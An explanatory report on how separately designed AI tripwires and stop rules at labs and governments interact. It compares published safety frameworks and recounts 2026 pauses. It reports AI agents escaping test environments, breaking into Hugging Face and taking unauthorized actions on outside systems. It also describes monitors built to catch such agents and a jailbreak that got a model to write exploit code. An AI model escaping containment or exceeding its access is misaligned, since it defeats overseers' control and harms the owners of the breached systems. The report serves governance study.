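# How Separately Designed AI Tripwires Interact Across Labs and States

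## What an AI tripwire is and how two of them can affect each other

An AI tripwire, or trigger, is a rule fixed in advance that ties an observed signal to an action such as a pause in training, a shutdown or, between states, retaliation. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, wrote many of the tripwires in force today. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set capability levels at which each company must strengthen its security and release controls. Governments have written triggers too, mostly based on the computing power used to train a model.

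Each lab and government writes its rule for its own purposes. The rules still interact, because labs compete, watch one another, and may depend on the same tests and suppliers. A stop at one company can change what happens under another company's rule, sometimes in a way neither planned.

### The four parts of a tripwire

A complete tripwire has a signal, a threshold, an action and a reset condition. An invented rule shows how they fit together.

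Suppose a company, Lab A, worries that its next model could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. Every month during training, it recruits volunteers with no background in biology, and the model guides them through a harmless laboratory procedure about as hard as a step in weapon-making. The signal is the share of volunteers who finish. When that share reaches the threshold of 30 percent, the action is to stop training the model and withhold it from customers. The reset condition, which must be met before training resumes, is that outside testers spend two weeks trying to get weapons advice from the model and fail.

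In March, 12 percent of the volunteers finish, and Lab A continues training. In June, 34 percent finish, and Lab A stops training. In July, the testers get past the model's safeguards on their third day, so training remains paused. In September, the testers try for the full two weeks and can't get past the safeguards, so Lab A resumes training.

The model in September can still do what it did in June. A model's capabilities rarely drop, so a lab that waited for the signal to fall back below the threshold might wait forever. Lab A's reset condition therefore measures the strength of the safeguards instead. It also gives people outside the company part of the decision, which will matter once a second lab needs the same people.

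Real rules often lack one of the parts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the labs' published rules, quotes a promise by Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, to delay or pause development "in the worst case" until it has mitigated or contained the danger. The review criticizes Magic for giving no explicit threshold for pausing and not saying what would count as sufficient mitigation. The rule therefore has an action but no threshold and only a vague reset condition, so a rival or a government could not tell from the text when Magic would stop or start again.

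### If-then commitments and capability evaluations

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky worked on the first proposals for such rules with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, is an early and detailed account of them. It calls them "if-then commitments", a term it credits to another paper. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready. X is the tripwire capability. Part of the appeal was political, because someone who thinks dangerous AI is a year away and someone who thinks it will never come can both sign. The second person expects the commitment to require little more than some testing.

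A follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposed six candidate capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, one is far cheaper mass persuasion, and the last is the ability to automate AI research. To qualify, a capability had to pose a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.

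Finding out whether a model has the capability is the hard part. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. For the weapons case, Karnofsky's primer describes the ideal experiment: give reasonably talented novices some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that has no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen, but this takes considerable time and money. They can also have human experts play the part of a future AI over chat and turn the transcripts into quick tests. When the primer was written, they most often just asked the model questions about biology and chemistry.

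A model that fails easy tests is probably nowhere near the tripwire, but one that passes may still be far from it. Karnofsky therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, as a backstop for when models pass everything else. Scores can also be too high if the model has memorised similar questions, or too low if the testers did not know how to get the model's best performance. To allow for such errors, a lab can build in a buffer and act when the capability looks near, before it is clearly present. Labs that choose their own tests and buffers will not all stop at the same point, even if they fear the same thing.

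Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, has since become more doubtful that such a threshold can be relied on heavily. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its rules, Karnofsky calls it a mistake to have imagined a single line that a model would visibly cross. A wide "grey zone" lies between failing to show that the risk is low and showing that it is high. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Two labs in that zone could look at the same results and honestly disagree about whether to stop.

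Computing power is a much cleaner signal. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer it because regulators can count it and act on it before a dangerous capability appears, whereas evaluations miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. They concede that it is an indirect measure and that someone has to keep lowering the threshold, because better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less computing power. They propose using broad capability tests to recalibrate the threshold.

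### Who starts the action

Tripwires also differ in how much a person has to do before anything happens, and there are roughly three degrees of this.

At the first degree, a person decides under a written rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, a designated officer approves decisions on developing and releasing models in light of the company's risk assessments, and decides how to interpret the policy. Anthropic has come to rely more on judgment over the years. In October 2024, it turned one threshold, for models able to copy themselves and operate independently, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would previously have triggered stricter safeguards automatically, but now leads to more testing.

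At the second degree, the action starts unless a person intervenes. OpenAI has been moving in this direction since July 2026, when its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a new procedure in which an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes if the monitor flags something worrying. If the staff on call cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This falls a little short of the second degree because, although pausing is the default, a person still has to do it. The report also describes infrastructure, then still in development, that would reach the second degree by ending a test automatically if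 nobody responds to the alert.

At the third degree, no person is involved. OpenAI has stated a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026). Automatic systems can also fail. In September 2026, an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed and a training run continued until a person stopped it, according to *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026).

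Some proposals go further than any lab has. *The Moral Check* (2026) would take people out of the decision to release a model if it crosses a critical limit. Its rule gives each critical hazard a number, which is 1 if the model stayed within the limit during adversarial testing and 0 if it did not, and multiplies them all together:

G = b₁ × b₂ × … × bₖ

A single zero makes the whole product zero, however well the model scores on the other hazards, and the model then loses the credential it needs for release. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose putting the trigger in the hardware, so that a large cluster of chips could shut down automatically if it exceeded a set amount of computing. Nobody has built this. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical obstacle to defining a compute threshold, but they give hardware-enabled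 enforcement their lowest readiness grade, reserved for technology without a working prototype. An international regime of compute thresholds, which *The Closing Window* (2026) examines, is also still a proposal.

Most AI triggers today are of the first degree, and no lab or government has publicly described a network in which fully automatic triggers at different organisations act on one another. Any account of how such a network would behave therefore relies on analogy with fields that have linked automatic stops, such as stock exchanges. Where people make the decisions, organisations affect each other through press statements, phone calls and guesses about a rival's motives. These links are slower than automatic ones, which gives people a chance to catch a mistake, but they are also much harder to predict.

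### Four kinds of coupling

Coupling is any link by which one party's trigger affects whether another party's trigger fires or resets. To illustrate the main kinds, suppose Lab A has a competitor, Lab B, with its own tripwire.

Two tripwires are most loosely linked when they rely on the same signal. If both labs use the same biology test, and its answers have leaked into their training data, both models pass by recalling the answers, and both labs stop over a danger that neither model poses. This is a common-cause error, in which one fault causes several triggers to give the wrong result at once. The link is easy to overlook because neither lab has done anything to the other. An outsider sees two companies reach the same conclusion and takes the second as confirmation of the first, even though both result from the same leak.

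Parties can also set different thresholds for the same signal. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, while a US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would have exceeded the EU threshold but not the US one.

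Two tripwires are more tightly linked when one party's action is another party's signal. When Lab A halts in June, a foreign government that has been watching for a breakthrough may take the halt as evidence of one and order its own developers to stop, or to hurry. Which response is more likely is far from clear and probably varies by rival. In his essay on the 2026 rewrite, Karnofsky argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. This is the judgment of an insider whose employer had just dropped what many people took for a promise to pause alone, and he does not name the companies.

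One tripwire can also affect another without a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI expected Anthropic's rewrite to influence other companies. It hoped they would copy the new public risk reports but worried that they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, one lab's edit to its rule would change the thresholds and actions in other companies' rules.

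A rule can also refer explicitly to other parties. The early version was the "escape clause" in Karnofsky's primer, which lets a developer abandon its commitments if someone who has made none is close to building a more capable model. The newer version is the competitor-contingent commitment, a promise whose content depends on what rival developers do. Anthropic, for example, commits to delaying a highly capable model under certain conditions while it has a clear lead, and only until it no longer believes it has one. The signal in this case is an estimate of what is happening inside another company. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds and will have to use its best judgment.

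The last kind of coupling occurs through a shared resource, and neither lab needs to know about the other's rules. Lab B might fix its own problem in June but stay stopped all summer because its reset condition requires outside testers who are busy with Lab A's weak safeguards. Testers' time is limited. Scribner reports that METR spent three weeks attacking a single system, the one Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. Cloud providers are another shared resource, since a provider that shuts down a data centre to stop one customer's model may also stop another customer's work. Chips could become a third. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Every developer using them would depend on whoever issues the authorisations.

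Coupled triggers can fail in ways that a single trigger cannot. In a cascade, each party's action helps set off the next party's, so a stop at one lab spreads to others whose own models did not warrant one. In a deadlock, each party waits for another to move first, as when two labs each refuse to restart before the other does. Mismatched triggers can also leave an exploitable gap, in which a developer continues dangerous work without setting off any of them, for instance by moving a training run to a country with a higher threshold.

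## What lab and government triggers say about other actors

How much one party's stop affects another's depends partly on the wording of their rules. Three leading labs publish rules long enough to compare part by part. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April 2026. In all three, people decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

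| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Capability tests and other evidence, written up every three to six months | Automated tests, with expert "deep dives" where needed | Early-warning tests and a wider risk assessment |
| Threshold | Four capability levels, of which only automated research can bring a duty to delay | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some domains |
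| Action | Delay development and release, in two competitive situations | High: no release without safeguards. Critical: halt development | No broad release without an approved safety case |
| Reset condition | A strong argument that the risk is contained, safety that matches rivals', or loss of the lead | OpenAI specifies safeguards good enough for the Critical level | An internal body approves the safety case |
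| Other parties | Rivals' progress and safety decide whether the duty to delay applies | Safeguards may drop if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones | Security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The labs differ most in the last row.

### Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments

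Anthropic distinguishes what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It sets four thresholds, each requiring particular protections: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. Only a model that crosses the research threshold counts as "highly capable" under the policy, and only a highly capable model can trigger a duty to delay. If a model could stand in for one of the few hundred people in the world who know how to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic would have to provide stronger protections but would have no written duty to stop.

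A model crosses the research threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly behind much of the change, and further acceleration is likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed. It admits that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

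An appendix to the policy then describes three situations and what Anthropic owes in each:

- Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must match or exceed the overall risk reduction of those competitors, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.
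- A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Many plausible futures fall outside this list. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival has strong safeguards while the other has almost none. Anthropic isn't in the lead, and its rivals aren't all safe, so neither duty to delay applies. The same is true if the second rival is merely secretive, because Anthropic needs strong evidence that the rival is safe before it has to match anyone. In such cases, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

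The duty to match also becomes less likely to apply as the number of rivals grows, because Anthropic is released from it if even one rival fails to demonstrate strong safeguards. If each rival independently had an 80 percent chance of demonstrating them, the condition would hold 80 percent of the time with one rival but only 41 percent with four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). These numbers are invented, and real labs are not independent, since a regulator could raise all their standards together.

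A lab in the lead can end its duty to delay in two ways. Anthropic can resume because it has made its model safe or because a rival has caught up, and in the second case the model may be as dangerous as it was when the delay began. Rivals therefore partly determine when Anthropic restarts, although they have strong reasons to hurry and may not know that it is waiting.

The risk created by rivals can also change who must approve a decision at Anthropic. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the company's risk reports. Anthropic may justify going ahead largely by pointing to the risk that other developers already create, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must then approve the report too. If the company uses this argument to accept a high level of risk, the report must also compare Anthropic's capabilities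 and safeguards with those of its competitors.

### The dispute over the unilateral pause

Anthropic's commitments did not always depend on what its rivals did. The version of its policy before 3.0 had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Anthropic now says that policy required it to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement, along with the apparent promise to pause even if others did not.

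Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem, which no party can solve alone because the danger to the world depends on every developer's models. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The one that paused falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be more dangerous than if that developer had kept going. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

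Some critics see a broken promise, and readers commenting on Karnofsky's essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued about what if-then commitments had originally meant. One pointed out that an earlier account relied mainly on government policy and discussed escape clauses. Another agreed but noted that the same text included a promise to delay development "if needed", and thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where other groups did not delay. The text also included a warning that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the board, so each side can find support in it.

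Whichever reading is right, anyone who planned around the old commitment has had to revise their plans. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. It has to publish each new version no later than the day that version takes effect, so a rival or a government might get no advance notice.

The conditional version also has a drawback that the collective-action argument leaves out. If a lab's promise is unconditional, other labs know they will not be alone in being cautious. A promise that lapses when any one rival is careless offers much less reassurance, and rivals who adopt the same wording can end up waiting for one another. Anthropic answers that commitments like these may help prevent an accidental race to the bottom, provided that other developers take safety seriously and show it in ways outsiders can check. That depends on considerable openness from competing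 companies.

At least one lab has recently stopped on its own. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI remains one of the leading developers, but an eleven-day pause is poor evidence of what a six-month pause would do. Anthropic's argument looks strong for a long pause but fairly weak for a short one, and its policy doesn't distinguish between them.

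### OpenAI's halt and the unfinished rewrite

On paper, OpenAI has the firmest stopping rule of the three. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. For hacking, that could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. At this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

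The halt applies whatever rivals do, but it depends on a standard that only OpenAI can write and that it had not written when it made the rule. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected at the time that the company had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can weigh test scores against other evidence, and the company's leadership has the final say on its recommendations.

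OpenAI addresses rivals in a separate clause on "marginal risk", the extra risk a model adds to what already exists in the world. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Because the clause covers Critical systems, it could in principle affect the standard for ending a halt.

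This clause lets OpenAI do less when a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's appendix can require Anthropic to do more when its rivals are careful. OpenAI must still stay stricter than the careless rival. But if that rival has almost no safeguards, this requires very little, and the main constraint is the requirement not to increase overall risk.

OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models became Critical, but didn't manage to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, rated the company's Astra model Critical for hacking under the existing framework, the first model to reach that level. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this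 as a rewrite already under way and noted that most of the framework dated from 2023.

The replacement does not appear to have come out by early December. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company was still working on a framework to codify this. It was still using the old levels in November, when EconoTimes reported that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked as Critical for hacking and High for self-improvement. For now, an outsider who wants to know when OpenAI would stop has to combine a 2025 framework with several later posts that partly supersede it.

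One of those posts, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, sets out safeguards for each stage from research to release, including a new automatic trigger. According to EconoTimes, if one of OpenAI's research models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. It also stops the output of frontier research models if the control system becomes unavailable, so a technical fault can cause a stop too. Under the previous summer's procedure, staff had to pause the work themselves. The signal comes entirely from inside OpenAI, and no other company's rule is known to respond to it.

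### Google and two other frameworks

Google's framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without additional protections. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests followed by a wider assessment, ending in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls these an improvement but describes the new governance section as thin, because the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment with little outside accountability.

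Google cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal body has approved the model's safety case, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company terms. Google also acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if much of the industry adopts them. Anthropic made its duties conditional based on much the same observation.

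Meta's Frontier AI Framework, in its 2025 version, built a similar dependence on other actors into the threshold itself. Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same, Meta's model would arguably no longer be unique, and the rival's release would have moved Meta's threshold with no change to the framework's text.

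In China, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. It sorts models into a green zone that allows routine use, a yellow zone that requires stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a red zone that calls for suspending development, deployment or both. The framework does not bind the Chinese companies that make the most widely used models.

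### What governments have the power to stop

The European Union has the most direct power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk or that it restrict, withdraw or recall its model, and can fine a provider that refuses. The computing threshold mentioned earlier only identifies which models get closer scrutiny. Officials must decide separately whether to stop a model. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern the European market, so a lab could comply and continue training elsewhere.

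No U.S. federal law requires a developer to stop when an AI model is found to have particular capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and lets the state seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. This gives a company's promises some legal force, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps legal requirements that go beyond its own policy in separate documents. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes as matched to the California law and the EU's code of practice.

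Courts could also order safeguards. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which the company's AI agents escaped their testing environments, and is seeking such an order, EconoTimes reported. The order could be binding, but it would come after the incidents, and nobody can know in advance what threshold would trigger it.

Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, China's regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service if the company commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China and impose duties on matters such as illegal content, personal data and the security of the service. They don't tie suspension to a test of whether a model could, for example, help design a pathogen or automate AI research.

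The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Under its first deadlines, reported by Reuters in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of these steps requires anyone to stop. They could still make the labs' own tripwires more likely to miss the same dangers, because all six companies would follow one standard and might share some auditors.

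The pattern extends beyond these cases. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully covered coordination, preservation and resumption. Even rules that can force a stop tend not to specify how to coordinate it with other parties' actions or how it ends.

### Which rules depend on whom

The table below lists the points at which one of the three labs' rules takes account of someone else's behaviour.

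| Rule | Whose behaviour matters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when in the lead | Any competitor close to a highly capable model | Ends the duty to delay |
| Anthropic, when rivals are safe | All competitors with a highly capable model | Sets the standard to match, unless one of them is careless |
| Anthropic, better safeguards | Any one competitor | Requires an effort to catch up |
| Anthropic's recommendations on model theft | Likely thieves, including states and other labs | Those bound by a credible safety regime no longer count as threats |
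| OpenAI, marginal risk | A rival with weaker safeguards | Allows OpenAI to lower its own |
| OpenAI, release decisions | Other companies with models past the same threshold | Changes the baseline against which OpenAI judges risk |
| Google, security | The industry as a whole | Limits the benefit of acting alone |

A rival's pause is not itself a signal in any of these entries, but it can still have an effect by changing who is ahead. If Anthropic's only close competitor stopped work for a long time, Anthropic might gain a clear lead, and its duty to delay would begin. The competitor's return could end that duty. The appendix does not require the two companies to tell each other what they are doing.

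The laws discussed above are simpler because each applies to the regulated company's own conduct. None requires a government to stop its own developers because another country has stopped. A government may still react to a foreign halt, but that would be a policy choice, which is harder for a lab to foresee than a legal requirement.

Rules about the same danger often define it differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's legal framework, according to Blockport, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would meet the second definition but not the first. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms on the scale of threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems,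 and expressly avoids adopting a statutory figure.

The lists of dangers differ too. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its legal framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI also has separate thresholds for hacking, while Anthropic's table has no row for it. The finding that made Astra a Critical model would therefore not, by itself, cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds, and two labs with models equally skilled at hacking would face quite different written duties.

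OpenAI and Anthropic plan different responses to similar biological capabilities. OpenAI would halt development of a model that let an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat. Anthropic's closest threshold is a model that a well-funded team could use in place of a world-leading specialist. At that point, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the most likely paths to such a biological weapon.

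The two companies measure the speed of self-improvement differently. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the fastest extended pace of progress it has seen without much help from AI. If AI tripled the pace of research, Anthropic could reach its threshold while OpenAI remained below its own speed threshold, although OpenAI might still reach the Critical level by building a superhuman research agent.

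OpenAI and Anthropic both measure weapons risk against a baseline from a fixed year. OpenAI measures how much more its model helps a novice than the tools available in 2021 would, and Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical weapons team with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's new release therefore doesn't make either company's model look less dangerous. Under Meta's test of uniqueness, a rival's release could have that effect.

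## What happened when real triggers fired

OpenAI first applied its rule for halting development in August 2026, to its Astra model. Two months earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to restrict two models, without relying on any rule written for AI. Company posts and press reports document both stops almost day by day, and can be checked for signs that rival labs or other governments stopped work, sped up or changed their rules as a result.

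### OpenAI's partial halt of Astra

The first of the two events that led to the stop was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous systems, that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI then suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, which delayed some of Astra's training.

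The second event came on the night of August 6, when OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its later posts and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describe what happened during the rest of the month.

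| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that lacks its new, stronger security controls |
| August 14 | Anthropic says its own safeguards make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses the two-week training pause and says its largest planned reinforcement-learning run is still on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
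| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical for hacking and judges its safeguards good enough for release |

OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI acted 25 days before the formal rating, because Astra might be Critical, but it paused only the Astra work that lacked the new controls and continued smaller-scale training under stricter conditions. On August 18, a significant number of research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work first in the queue. When the Critical rating came, the large run had already been going for four days, although OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

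Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal rating, OpenAI had nothing left to halt, because by then it considered its safeguards adequate. If it began on August 7, the partial pause did not satisfy the rule as written. OpenAI never had to settle the question, because Astra was never officially Critical while officially lacking adequate safeguards. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this order of events, but any company that controls both the rating and the safeguards can finish the safeguards before issuing the rating.

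OpenAI also decided when to restart. In its account of August 28, it writes only that "we restarted" the run once new safety and security requirements were in place, and it names no officer, committee or outside evaluator who approved the restart. OpenAI drew up those requirements after the stop began, so a rival or a government reading the framework in July could not have worked out what would end the pause.

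### Did anyone react to Astra?

Anthropic is the obvious lab to check for a knock-on effect. On September 1, it disclosed that it too had paused some training after its agents gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by September, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

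OpenAI's stop probably did not cause Anthropic's, because Anthropic's pauses followed incidents it had disclosed in July, before OpenAI said anything about Astra. OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged Anthropic to go public, but there is no direct evidence of that. A shared cause fits the evidence better. Both companies had just seen agents misbehave in tests, and both had endorsed an open letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help build a way of slowing development. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter for both pauses.

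Anthropic's August 14 statement also shows how little a rival can learn from what a lab says in public. The statement may have been accurate, since pausing some training environments is not the same as pausing a model. But readers would not have guessed from it that Anthropic had paused anything that summer.

A White House official told Axios that the US government knew about the Astra delay because OpenAI volunteered the information (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). The administration was already working on a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed some companies that week. There is no public evidence that the administration told another lab to stop, or that any foreign government stopped, accelerated or changed a rule because of Astra.

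In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. This was a real shift in what the companies said they wanted, but it followed a summer of incidents at several labs, of which Astra was only one part.

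The lack of evidence for a reaction is fairly weak evidence that there was none. Labs rarely publish their training schedules, so a competitor that used August to catch up would probably have left no public trace.

### The 30-minute pause

The monitoring system behind OpenAI's 30-minute rule came out of the summer. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which examine the full sequence of events. Because OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm, an agent could keep working for about an hour before anyone pauses it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

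Nolan calls this an "automatic pause", although staff have to carry it out. Anthropic described a system with less human involvement. It scans a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI's monitoring of the released version of Astra can also interrupt tasks automatically. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue. When another company's software is using Astra directly, the task stops without anyone at either company deciding to stop it. OpenAI warns that the monitoring will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time.

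These automatic stops are small. They end one task, or one agent's session, and leave the model running for everyone else.

### How an order about foreign nationals withdrew two models from everyone

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable was for the public, and its automated filters diverted risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence.

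Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's filters, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to the newsletter *AI #173*, Amazon told the government, and officials called Amodei. He explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they complained that he was not taking the matter seriously enough.

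At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by turning off both models for everyone. American customers lost access too, although the government had not asked for that.

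Besides the missing nationality check, there was a mismatch in scope. The evidence concerned one prompting technique, the order covered a class of people, and Anthropic's switch worked on whole models. Even if Anthropic had been able to carry out the order exactly, the order would have addressed the danger poorly, because an American could use the same technique. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) presents this as a response worked out closely with the government.

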